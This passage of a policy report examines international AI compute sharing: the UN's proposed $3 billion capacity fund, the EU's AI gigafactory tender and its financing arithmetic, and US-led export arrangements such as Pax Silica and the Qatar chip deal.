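The fund would concentrate on moving countries from tier 0 to tier 1. The UN calls the target a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", made up of skills, compute, data and models, along with a national strategy and some international cooperation. It expects this minimum to be about the same size in most countries at first. A small island state therefore needs roughly the same capacity as a larger country, at a higher cost per person, which strengthens the case for sharing it.

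For these countries the UN favours a small amount of local compute supplemented by cloud services, which costs less at the start than a national data centre. But much of the fund's spending on compute could then go to the large cloud companies, unless public centres such as CSC and CSCS offer computing time instead.

Other announcements of money for AI had been larger but vaguer. In early 2025 a summit in Rwanda resolved to create a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa. The UN warned that many aspects of such announcements were preliminary and that several had no identified source of money. Even if the fund covered all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might still get nothing.

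### What $3 billion could buy

The UN suggested an initial $1–3 billion to move a first group of countries up a tier in two to four years. Guterres later set the target at $3 billion.

The fund would serve mostly countries that are among the world's least developed, landlocked or small islands. There are 92 of these. Dividing the money equally among all of them gives a rough idea of its size:

- $3 billion divided by 92 is about $33 million per country.
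- If a quarter goes on compute and the rest on skills, data and models, each country has about $8 million for chips.
- The New Carlisle data centre cost at least $47,000 for each H100 equivalent, including the building. At that price, $8 million pays for about 175.
- Running continuously, 175 chips provide about 1.5 million GPU-hours a year.

Electricity and staff would cost extra, and a small site would probably pay more per chip. Ignoring differences between the chips, 1.5 million GPU-hours would be about thirteen times the yearly rate at which the University of Southern Denmark received time on LUMI in 2026. Three grants of the size the Swiss AI Initiative considers large would use all of it. The fund would therefore give a country's universities a substantial amount of computing time, though nothing close to what developing frontier AI models takes.

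The UN proposed a steering committee of donors, UN bodies and other interested parties, including representatives of recipient countries. Independent experts would assess proposals, while smaller donors and civil society groups would have an advisory role. The fund would close once it had met its goals. Recipients would have more formal influence than researchers have at EuroHPC, although their influence would depend largely on how the committee divided its votes.

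The UN wanted independent evaluations and a public report each year on whether countries had gained AI capability, whether they were using it, and how this had affected development. These would be much better than the public record on ICAIN. The proposed financial reports would be less informative because they would give only the fund's overall spending. The physics grid publishes each centre's pledge, and a donor or a recipient's parliament could reasonably expect the same detail about each grant.

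### Ways to raise the money

Governments and charities would provide the fund's core money. The UN also looked for less conventional sources, such as a donation from large technology platforms equal to 0.01–0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion this way would require $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate, or $30 trillion at the lower rate.

One model for this is the charge on airline tickets that supports Unitaid, a global health organisation. It has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year. At that pace, the AI fund would need more than twenty years to reach $3 billion. Even a successful charge of this kind would probably be a useful supplement, not the quick start the UN wanted.

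Borrowing against donors' pledges could make the money available sooner. Donors to Gavi, the vaccine alliance, make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years. The World Bank turns those pledges into bonds and sells them, Gavi gets the proceeds immediately, and the donors' payments go to the investors over time. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the first five years. The UN thought similar bonds would suit data centres in particular, because they need a lot of money upfront.

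The bonds suit chips less well than vaccines. A vaccine may protect a child for life, but AI chips lose much of their value within a few years. With a 20-year bond, donors could still be paying for the first chips after the recipient had replaced them several times. The bonds make more sense for power lines, buildings and fibre-optic cable, which last much longer.

The UN also suggested that creditors cancel some of a country's debt if it spent an equivalent amount on AI. This would help governments that spend most of their budgets on repayments, but it would also steer them towards AI when they might prefer to spend the money on schools or clinics.

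The most encouraging precedent is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002 and works in over 100 countries. It releases money as programmes meet agreed targets. An AI fund could copy this, but would need to choose its targets carefully, because it is much easier to count chips installed or people trained than to tell whether either has improved harvests or clinics.

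### From New Delhi to Bridgetown

Saudi Arabia and Kenya promoted the advisory body's other idea, a global network for AI capacity, at an event in New York in September 2025, according to Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event*. A network can start with existing centres before anyone raises a large fund.

In February 2026 Guterres took both ideas to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reports that he wanted the money to support skills, data capacity and affordable computing power. In *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, he pointed out that $3 billion was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue. The industry could clearly afford the fund, but no company was obliged to pay. India, the summit's host, has proposed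 its own sharing platform, Maitri.

The network advanced faster than the fund. By July more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for it, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). However, nominating an existing centre takes little effort and does not by itself give foreign researchers any machine time. Guterres gave the figure in a speech at an AI conference in Shanghai, a year after the UN's financing report. In the same speech, he promised to present recommendations for the fund soon.

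On 23 November 2026 Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Participants proposed that governments, companies and philanthropists give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of GPUs, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They also called for more investment in AI capacity in poorer countries.

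Regional pools would be full compute consortia, because their members would have to agree on a site, how to split the running costs and how to allocate time. A UN grant, by contrast, could let each government buy its own chips or cloud credits. About 30 countries have settled those questions in EuroHPC, but they had a budget of billions and the European Commission to keep them working together. Caribbean or African countries could save a lot by not building separate small data centres. They would need a host with dependable electricity and good connections to its neighbours, and the other members would have to trust the host not to cut them off.

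*UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the UN's account of the Bridgetown summit on allAfrica, still says that Guterres "has proposed" the fund. The fund has no known money yet, and it will lose its most prominent advocate when Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

### Donations in the United States

America's NAIRR pilot, which also relies partly on donated resources, has roughly 5,000 H100s. Running continuously, they would supply about 44 million GPU-hours a year. That is about 29 times what the average country supported by the UN fund would get in the calculation above.

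Companies that help American researchers may gain favour with a government that regulates them and buys from them, and researchers trained on a company's chips or cloud may become its customers or employees. Those benefits are smaller, at least in the short term, when a company donates through ICAIN to a crop scientist in Kenya. NAIRR also operates under one government, whereas ICAIN had to plan its organisation and look for money while starting its pilots.

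Even so, the pilot is small by American standards, although its donors have strong reasons to give. A worldwide scheme based on donations should probably not be expected to do better without a dependable public budget.

### Whether chips are the main shortage

The day before the Bridgetown summit, the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI published a brief that put less emphasis on chips than the summit's participants did. The panel concluded that countries could benefit from AI without building frontier models, and that investment was scarcest in data. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the panel thought countries could produce useful language models at modest cost by combining openly available models, rented compute and carefully selected local data.

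Data and local knowledge matter partly because existing models perform worse in many underrepresented languages. In some of these languages, users can also get around a model's safety protections more easily, according to the *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN Innovation Network (UNIN). To find such faults, a country needs native speakers who can write good tests, and extra GPUs don't help much with that.

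The amounts of compute involved support the panel's view. Stanford researchers made Alpaca by adapting an existing model, and the final training took only 24 GPU-hours. Training a model the size of Finland's Poro from scratch on a trillion tokens would take about 140,000 GPU-hours at the speed assumed earlier. Few languages have close to a trillion tokens of digital text, so many countries could not make good use of that much compute on their own language even if someone donated it.

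Other shortages are more basic. Guterres said in Shanghai that a third of humanity is still offline. In 2024, 59% of UN member states and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. Skilled people are scarce too. The UN's AI Skills Coalition aimed to train 10,000 people by the end of 2025, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.7*. Even if every place went to the 92 vulnerable countries, that would be little more than 100 people per country.

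Limited electricity is a good reason not to build data centres in some countries, but a weaker reason not to donate computing time to them. A researcher in Nairobi who uses the LUMI supercomputer needs a computer and a decent internet connection, while LUMI draws its power in Finland. This matters for countries like Lesotho, the first to use a new UN guide to writing national AI strategies. *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*, from the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, describes Lesotho's starting problem as access to compute when energy and water are limited. Remote machines could ease that problem, but they would make Lesotho dependent on a foreign host.

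National averages also don't describe the people ICAIN was meant for. Data Science Africa's members already had expertise, and some were working on weather and crop disease. A lack of computing time may well limit such a group's next experiment. Compute and skills also depend on each other, since it is hard to learn to train large models without a machine to practise on. The UN's financing report argues that basic local capacity would help countries keep talented people who might otherwise emigrate.

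Renting chips, as the panel suggests, requires money that many African laboratories don't have. A laboratory could spend a cash grant on GPU-hours, labelled photographs or a backup generator, whichever it needed most, but it can't exchange donated GPU-hours for other things. Donors like giving GPU-hours because a supercomputing centre can provide them from a machine it already owns, but the recipient may need something else more.

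Donated supercomputer time seems well suited to the weather pilot, because training a weather model is a large job with an end date. But once the model works, somebody has to run it every day for as long as farmers rely on the forecasts, and that requires funding that continues after the research grant ends. The plant-disease pilot probably needs people to collect and label photographs more than it needs a supercomputer.

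## Europe's AI gigafactories: industrial consortia with public customers, 2025 to 2026

An AI gigafactory is a planned European data centre with at least three times as many AI chips as JUPITER, the most powerful machine in EuroHPC's network of AI factories. Companies and investors would finance, build and run it, and the EU and national governments would commit in advance to buying some of its computing time. This differs from ICAIN, whose partners donate computing time, and from EuroHPC, whose members own the machines they share.

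No gigafactory exists yet. EuroHPC is still collecting bids, and Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target for opening.

### From an announcement to a tender

The European Commission announced the plan in February 2025 and likened it to a "CERN for AI", although CERN has no private owners. An informal call for interest drew 77 proposals for sites in countries including Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Spain, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. The proposals didn't commit anyone to build, but they encouraged the Commission, which raised the number of sites it would support to seven, as Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports.

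Council Regulation 2026/150, adopted on 16 January 2026, widened EuroHPC's mandate so that it could support AI gigafactories. The EU and the participating states could either pay part of the cost of the computing equipment directly or guarantee to buy an equivalent amount of computing time. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) notes that the tender uses the second option. A direct payment would have helped the builders more, because they need money before they have computing time to sell, but the guarantee is safer for taxpayers, who pay nothing if the site never opens.

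Governments could also invest money left over from the EU's pandemic recovery fund, but the fund's deadline was in August 2026, according to a Council of the European Union paper on the draft regulation. EuroHPC JU had planned to open the call in "February 2026 or later" and opened it on 30 July. A government that wanted to use recovery money would therefore have had to set it aside before knowing whether its site had won.

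### How the public purchase works

EuroHPC and the national authorities are buying together, under an agreement they signed before the call opened. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. A consortium finds a site, investors and customers, and quotes a price per chip-hour for the whole contract.
2. Independent experts help EuroHPC score the bids. Its Governing Board ranks them, and EuroHPC offers contracts to the highest-ranked until the money runs out.
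3. The winners have up to 18 months to build their sites and pass a technical audit.
4. Once a site opens, the EU and the states pay for computing time in instalments over five years.
5. If the next EU budget includes money for it, the consortium expands the site within 12 months and the public buys more time.

The EU's purchases from a site cannot exceed 17% of the cost of the site's computing infrastructure, and one or more states must buy at least as much as the EU does. The consortium pays for the building, the electricity and the staff. A government that has promised to buy computing time owes nothing if no site in its country wins, though it may choose to buy time elsewhere.

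This arrangement makes the public an "anchor customer", a buyer whose advance commitment helps a facility raise money. Banks lend more readily against a signed five-year contract than against a sales forecast. But governments could still be paying a rate agreed in 2027 when they make their last instalments around 2033. If computing gets much cheaper in the meantime, taxpayers bear the loss on this part of the capacity. The specifications offer some protection for the expansion by barring increases in the price per unit of performance.

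Public buyers would get managed services, which cost more than bare chips. At first, half of the public buyers' computing time at a medium-sized site, and 40% at a large one, would go to ready-to-use models and similar services for small companies and public administrations without AI specialists. The rest would mainly go to development platforms where scientists and engineers can train and adapt their own models. Managed services should help newcomers, who often struggled to use earlier shared machines.

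This arrangement may help less with frontier research. If a public laboratory needs a very large block of chips for one training run, the consortium only has to make its best effort to provide the chips alongside its commercial work.

### A worked example

Suppose a consortium plans to spend €3 billion on computing infrastructure:

- The EU can buy computing time worth up to 17% of €3 billion, or €510 million.
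- If the EU reaches that limit, the states must buy at least another €510 million.
- Public purchases then total at least €1.02 billion, equal to 34% of the infrastructure cost.

The private partners still have to raise the whole €3 billion, and more for the building, because the public money arrives only after the site opens. Part of the public money will pay for electricity and staff.

The tender also sets a fixed ceiling on EU funding for each site. Only a large site that expanded could receive €510 million.

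| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size at opening, in H100-equivalent chips | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU purchases in the first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU purchases in the expansion, if funded | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Most the EU could spend in total | €500 million | €1 billion |

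In the first phase the EU pays the fixed sum or 17%, whichever is lower. For a medium site, 17% would be the lower figure only if the computing infrastructure cost less than about €590 million. At New Carlisle's cost per chip, 25,000 H100s would cost roughly $1.2 billion, including the building. The EU will therefore probably pay the fixed sum at first, and the 17% formula may matter only when sites expand.

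### €30 billion announced, €1 billion committed

*Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) breaks down the €30 billion reported in most headlines into about €10 billion from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors. EuroHPC estimates that each site needs at least €4–5 billion, so seven sites would cost at least €28–35 billion.

Only €1 billion of the EU's money is firm, as Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out. The minimum match from member states brings that to €2 billion, about 7% of the headline figure. The EU's other €4 billion depends on its 2028 to 2034 budget, which it has yet to adopt, and on the creation of a successor to EuroHPC. The Commission hopes investors will contribute the €20 billion.

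The EU can't legally promise money from a budget that doesn't exist, so some of this gap was unavoidable. But bidders must submit a binding plan to reach full size while four-fifths of the EU's possible purchases remain uncertain.

How much computing the firm money would buy depends on prices that bidders have yet to offer. At New Carlisle's cost, an H100 used continuously for five years costs just over $1 an hour before electricity, staff and profit, so €2 an hour is a reasonable guess. At that price:

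- The EU and the states spend €200 million at a medium site over five years, which buys 100 million GPU-hours, or 20 million a year.
- The site's 25,000 chips provide about 219 million GPU-hours a year.
- The public therefore gets about 9% of the site's computing time.

The same calculation gives about 11% for a large site. These shares would be smaller for managed services, which would cost more than €2 an hour. Even so, 20 million GPU-hours is the most the Swiss AI Initiative planned to distribute in 2026. All seven sites together would give the public about 200 million a year, more than four times what America's NAIRR pilot could supply in 2025. This would widen access much more than anything EuroHPC has offered.

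At their minimum sizes after expansion, the seven sites together would have 600,000 H100 equivalents, or 40% of what Colossus 2, a frontier site, has today. Consortia may build more than the minimum, but the EU won't pay extra for the additional capacity.

### Deadlines and missing bids

EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) announced a deadline of 12 November 2026 for all seven sites. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no offers had arrived and that the Commission had moved the deadline to 3 December.

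Two weeks later EuroHPC extended the deadline for consortia bidding to build a medium site from 3 December to 4 February 2027, but left the deadline for large sites unchanged. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that all member states needed time to complete their budget procedures and submit financial commitments. For technical reasons, anyone with a draft or finished bid in the system had to enter it again.

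The lack of bids in October is weak evidence that bidders weren't interested. They gain nothing by submitting three weeks early, and they can use the time to negotiate with lenders and suppliers. They also need to know how much their governments will contribute, since the EU pays only if a state does. As of 5 December, nobody had publicly reported whether any bids for large sites had arrived by the 3 December deadline.

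Better evidence of difficulty comes from a potential bidder, Deutsche Telekom. Its chief executive, Tim Höttges, said in November that the company was "somewhat disappointed" with the tender and had not decided whether to invest. According to Bernhard's *Ausverkauft*, Höttges had understood that public buyers would account for 30–35% of a site's use, but found that this applied only to the computing part. Their share of the whole site would be 10–15% at most, and Telekom's investors could not currently finance a site on that basis.

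The first figure probably comes from adding the EU's 17% to the states' 17%. The second is close to the estimate of 9–11% above. Höttges also said that operators would have to keep 60% of their capacity available for the public sector, and that this would leave expensive chips idle. The 60% figure is hard to reconcile with the amount of time the public can afford. In the specifications, 60% is the share of the public's time at a large site that goes to development platforms, so it is unclear what Höttges had in mind.

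Telekom might be complaining publicly while the tender is open in order to get better terms. But its arithmetic is correct, and a consortium does have to find other customers for about nine-tenths of its first chips.

### The Iberian bid

Spain and Portugal planned a joint bid with sites at Móra la Nova in Catalonia and Sines on the Portuguese coast. The Spanish side includes the telecoms company Telefónica, the builder ACS, the bank Santander, the AI company Multiverse Computing, the state technology investor SETT and the Catalan government. In September, Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) described the bid as far from meeting the EU's deadlines.

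The two countries still had no agreement on 21 October, according to Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026). In mid-November the Catalan government nevertheless approved the sale of more than 132,000 square metres of land for the site, with the bid due by 3 December, as Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026) reports.

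Reports differ on how much Spain and Portugal have committed. Economía Digital gives €200 million from the two countries for the first phase and another €50 million from Spain for the second. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) reports that Portugal alone approved up to €200 million. Either amount would be enough to match the EU's first-phase purchases at a large site. The second-phase money falls well short, because Spain's €50 million would bring in only €50 million of the €800 million the EU might offer. States can raise their commitments later, and will have to if they want a full-sized gigafactory.

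Permits could be another obstacle. Markus Kemper, who heads the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce, said German investors were attracted by Portugal's cheap energy but worried about its bureaucracy. Slow permits matter more than usual because the winners have only 18 months to open.

### One gigafactory in four countries

AI Gigafactory Northern is a cross-border bid announced on 16 November by the network-equipment maker Nokia, the telecoms company Telia, the energy-storage company Skeleton, and two AI cloud companies, Nscale and Verda. They plan sites in Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia and Valmiera in Latvia, and are looking for one in Sweden. Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, reports that the partners want to run the sites as one gigafactory under European governance. Nokia would supply the network connecting them, and Nscale and Verda would provide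 the platforms for training and running models.

The tender allows this if there is only one site per country and all the sites share a single management and business model. At least one site must also reach 75,000 chips after expansion. A smaller site qualifies if fast fibre links it to the main one and it serves the whole in some way, such as providing backup or balancing the workload.

The states can share the cost of matching the EU's purchases. In EuroHPC's example for a large project, one state pays €120 million and another €80 million. If only one of the sites is full-sized, the EU divides its purchases in proportion to the number of chips at each. A country with 40,000 chips would get €160 million of the EU's €200 million, and one with 10,000 would get €40 million. If two sites are full-sized, they get equal amounts.

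A bid like Northern's therefore combines two consortia, one of companies that have to agree on who builds and owns what, and one of governments that have to agree on how much each will buy. Finland, Estonia and Sweden have experience with this from LUMI, but LUMI is in one building and has one owner. In a gigafactory, moving chips from one country to another would also shift EU funding between them.

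The distance between the sites limits what they could do together. Oulu and Valmiera are more than 800 kilometres apart, so a signal takes at least four milliseconds to travel between them, far longer than between chips in the same building. Chips that train a large model together exchange data constantly, so the partners would probably keep each big training run at one site and use the others for smaller jobs and for running finished models, work that is much easier to spread across sites. The four countries would gain some resilience and a share of the investment, but four sites of 25,000 chips would be less useful for frontier training than one site of 100,000.

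### Foreign cloud companies as anchor customers

Europe's governments say they want gigafactories in order to depend less on American technology, and the tender's conditions reflect this. Each site must be in the EU, and Europeans must own and control the company that coordinates it. Staff in the EU must run the core systems, and data about the site's operations must stay in the EU, beyond the reach of foreign courts and security services.

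Foreign companies can still join a consortium. According to Economía Digital's *Bruselas abre las gigafactorías de IA a países de fuera* (2026), firms from the United States, Britain, Japan and India are among those eligible. They can also take the more controversial role of anchor customer, renting a large part of a site. An American cloud company could rent thousands of chips and use them to run services that it sells to its own clients. Under the specifications, these services "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty".

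Open Future, which campaigns for public digital infrastructure, objects that the companies with enough demand to fill a gigafactory are likely to be the ones whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. It cites the Commission's impact assessment for another law, which found that European data-centre operators often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google to recover their investment faster. A gigafactory operator would have the same incentive. If it leased to them, public money would have helped build more capacity for the three companies that already lead the market.

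Before the tender, the European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 European AI companies, wrote to EuroHPC's Governing Board in support of gigafactories as a way for Europeans to avoid depending solely on foreign providers (*Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process*, 2026). Its members also have a commercial interest, since they would compete with the cloud companies for the chips.

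The case for admitting the cloud companies is mainly financial. If public customers buy only about a tenth of the computing time, somebody has to buy the rest, and a long lease from a rich company would reassure lenders. Without the cloud companies, the site may be smaller or not built at all. A European operator would own the building and collect the rent, which is arguably better for Europe than the same American company building its own data centre nearby.

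EuroHPC treats this as a temporary solution. Bidders that start with a few large customers must explain how they will bring in more European ones, on a "clear, proportionate and time-bound" schedule. But if a cloud company leases the first chips for five years, European start-ups will get old hardware when the lease ends. A credible schedule would have to reserve some of the new chips for them, either at the start or in the expansion, which has no funding yet.

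Much depends on European demand. Telekom's AI data centre in Munich opened in February 2026 and was sold out by November, with customers including Siemens and Daimler Truck. Ferri Abolhassan, who runs Telekom's IT subsidiary, said the company had enough interest to fill six or seven more floors. But the Munich site will draw only 20 megawatts after its current expansion, while a full-sized gigafactory needs 120 or 150. Telekom also has an established sales force and many industrial clients, which a new consortium might lack. Abolhassan said money, land and even electricity were available, and that the hard part was finding enough customers.

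Even with the exemption, screening of users applies to the whole site, including chips that a cloud company rents and resells. A Public Governance Body must first approve any contract with a foreign customer whose involvement raises concerns about the EU's security or strategic interests. It also monitors what types of users a site serves and must approve any substantial change of ownership. EuroHPC's critics are right that these rules don't make an American cloud service European. A hospital that bought computing time through the public share would have the tender's legal protections for its data, but one that bought from an American company at the same site might not.

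Excluding foreign customers would not end Europe's dependence on foreign chips. Bidders must have a plan for European software, which should be running within four years of opening, but they may choose whether to propose European chips, depending on whether they think them good enough. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure chip supplies, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. All three companies are American, so gigafactories would depend on US export policy, as EuroHPC's supercomputers already do.

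## Groupings led by the United States and China, 2025 to 2026

The US government decides who may buy the American chips that Europe's gigafactories, and most other large data centres, will need. In January 2025 it planned to ration them with quotas for most of the world. It dropped that plan four months later and now relies on agreements with individual governments, export packages that American companies put together, and Pax Silica, a group of friendly countries that cooperate on the AI supply chain. China has founded an intergovernmental AI organisation in Shanghai and is drafting its own export controls.

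Both governments like to call these arrangements partnerships. In practice, the partners seldom get a vote on who receives chips or computing time.

### Quotas for most of the world

President Biden's administration announced the AI diffusion rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. Earlier US controls had focused on China and a few dozen other countries. The new rule would have required a US licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, though it would have treated some buyers differently from others (Caixin Global, *Detailed Explanation of New US Export Controls on AI Chips*, 2025).

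The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy almost as many chips as they liked. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could buy almost none. Every other country had a quota of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, which it could double by signing a security agreement with the US government. Small orders did not count towards the quota, and companies that the US government had vetted could exceed it.

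A quota of 50,000 H100s equals one thirtieth of Colossus 2. The quotas would also have complicated Europe's plans, because they applied to only some EU countries. Spain and Finland were in the top tier, while Portugal and Estonia had quotas, as did Switzerland, outside the EU. A medium-sized gigafactory in Portugal, once expanded to 75,000 chips, would have exceeded the country's basic quota by 50%, unless a vetted company built it.

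On the day the United States announced the rule, China's commerce ministry objected that it would severely damage companies around the world, including American ones, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* (2025). The Trump administration also came to see the rule as harmful to American companies. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would withdraw the rule, arguing that it would stifle American innovation, burden companies with new paperwork and harm relations with dozens of countries by ranking them as second-tier.

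The diplomatic complaint was fair, since the countries with quotas included Israel, India, Singapore and Poland. Once the rule was gone, most countries, including these four, could keep buying advanced chips without a US licence. China and the few dozen other countries that the earlier controls covered, including the Gulf states, still needed one.

The rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, formally rescinded it in November 2026. The agency noted in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that the rule had "never been enforced".

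### Export packages from American companies

President Trump's Executive Order 14320 set up the American AI Exports Program. The administration renamed it the American SI Exports Program because a later order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language. The programme's consortia are groups of suppliers that sell together. They don't pool computing power, and their foreign customers are not members.

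Each group forms around an anchor company and offers a "full stack" of AI hardware, data services, models, security and applications. The Commerce Department reviews the package against national security and foreign policy requirements. American commercial diplomats then offer the approved packages to foreign governments and companies from what the department calls a "menu". According to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), approved groups also get faster export-control reviews, priority referrals for federal financing and priority in talks between governments. The program excludes Chinese companies and technology (Simpson Thacher, *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program*, 2026).

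Companies submitted 78 applications between April and June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, says this was three times what officials had expected and that they worried about having too few staff for the work. A staff shortage could become a bottleneck, because the promised benefits consist largely of officials' time.

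On 16 November the Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, and several lead more than one. Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) points out that selection brings government support but no export contract. A second route opened on 30 November for groups that form around a particular foreign deal. These groups need to supply only the layers the deal requires.

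A "full stack" may have little to do with owning chips. The package from the software company Salesforce, for example, runs on Salesforce's own cloud system. A subsidiary manages the data, and the AI agents are built on models from Salesforce and other companies. A ministry that bought the package would get a working service, but no computers whose time it could allocate to its own researchers.

Salesforce also says that its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, which illustrates the main criticism of the programme. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should use the programme as a tool of economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The new route for single deals could serve that purpose if officials reserve it for sales that would otherwise fall through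 or go to a Chinese supplier, but it could equally end up speeding approval for companies that already have a buyer.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica began on 12 December 2025, when Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore, Israel and Britain signed a declaration with the United States, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, leads it. It aims to secure everything AI hardware depends on, from minerals and energy to finished chips, and to reduce reliance on China.

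Pax Silica's membership grew fast. India joined early in 2026, and more parties signed at a summit in Washington on 25 June. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) counts nine new signatories, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports a list of ten. Combs's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) puts the total at 24 members and mentions a new shipping scheme called Pax Pass. The European Commission signed for the EU on the same day. Its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) gives the reasons as stronger supply chains, better coordination with trusted partners and new opportunities for European business.

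The State Department also published a declaration on AI policy, in which nearly three dozen countries commit to favouring growth over strict regulation. More countries have signed it than belong to Pax Silica, so a government can evidently sign the declaration without joining Pax Silica. The United States is asking its partners to regulate lightly, the opposite of Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries would accept safety rules in return for a supply of chips.

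Nobody has publicly reported that a member has received chips or computing time through Pax Silica. It has no known shared machine and no public pledges of capacity. Without something like the physics grid's published pledges, outsiders cannot tell whether membership has changed anything.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, reports that some observers see Pax Silica as a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The membership makes this plausible, since Japan and South Korea make equipment, materials and memory that chipmakers everywhere need, and the EU is home to ASML. But restricting a supplier's sales costs that supplier's country money, and a declaration cannot force a government to accept that loss. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) calls the initiative novel, though not the first of its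 kind, and leaves open whether it will succeed.

### 300,000 chips for Qatar

The Gulf states have the money and energy for very large data centres, and they can't fill them without US export licences. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced an agreement with Qatar covering the years to 2028. Under it, the department will authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips:

- up to 100,000 for QAI, Qatar's national AI company
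- up to 200,000 for data centres in Qatar that US companies operate

*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026) lists the deal's security conditions. The data centres must control physical and remote access and follow "know your customer" rules, which require establishing who is really renting the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance continuously. The department says its earlier deals in the region also contain rigorous security requirements.

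These conditions govern use more strictly than the rules at most shared European facilities. EuroHPC audits costs and hours, whereas the US government wants to know who the users are, including remote users. The announcement does not describe how inspectors would work, and there is no record yet of a customer turned away or a site penalised. Confirming that the chips are still where Qatar says they are is a further technical problem.

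QAI's part alone would be very large by the standards of public compute, especially for a country of about three million people. If the 100,000 chips were H100s running continuously, they would supply about 876 million GPU-hours a year, more than four times what European governments could expect to buy at all seven gigafactories in their first phase. The chips will probably be newer and faster than H100s, which would widen the gap.

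All of this is only permission to export, and the 300,000 is a maximum. The announcement doesn't give the number of chips shipped, and someone still has to pay for the chips, buildings and power.

The split between the two groups of chips matters as much as the total, because the American operators would answer first to the US government if relations worsened. Qatar will host two chips under those operators for every one that goes to its own company. The agreement is a bilateral deal, not a consortium. Qatar's government negotiated it and could presumably refuse it, but after signing it has no vote on the licences.

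### Licences for friends and rivals

Four days before the Qatar announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule that ended the diffusion rule and created new controls. These controls show that membership in Pax Silica gives little protection.

Companies now need a US licence to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau says these countries present a higher than normal risk of chips being diverted elsewhere. Singapore, an original signatory of Pax Silica, lost its licence-free access eleven months after signing. American companies that meet reporting requirements can still send chips to their own data centres in the five countries without a licence, so Singapore can host an American company's data centre more easily than it can get chips for its own.

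The rule's other main target is remote access, since a Chinese company that can't buy chips may be able to rent them in another country. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre, wherever it is, will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence or risk losing future supplies. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

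A gigafactory in Europe that uses American chips would need permission from Washington to rent a large block of them to a Chinese company, even if its owner and staff were European and half of its customers were in Brussels. Many European governments would be happy to refuse such a customer anyway, but they would not be making the decision.

The US commerce secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting other officials. The bureau also threatens import restrictions or a lower status in the export-control system for countries that tolerate evasion. A country that can buy chips without a licence today therefore can't be sure it will still be able to in the future.

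### The World AI Cooperation Organization

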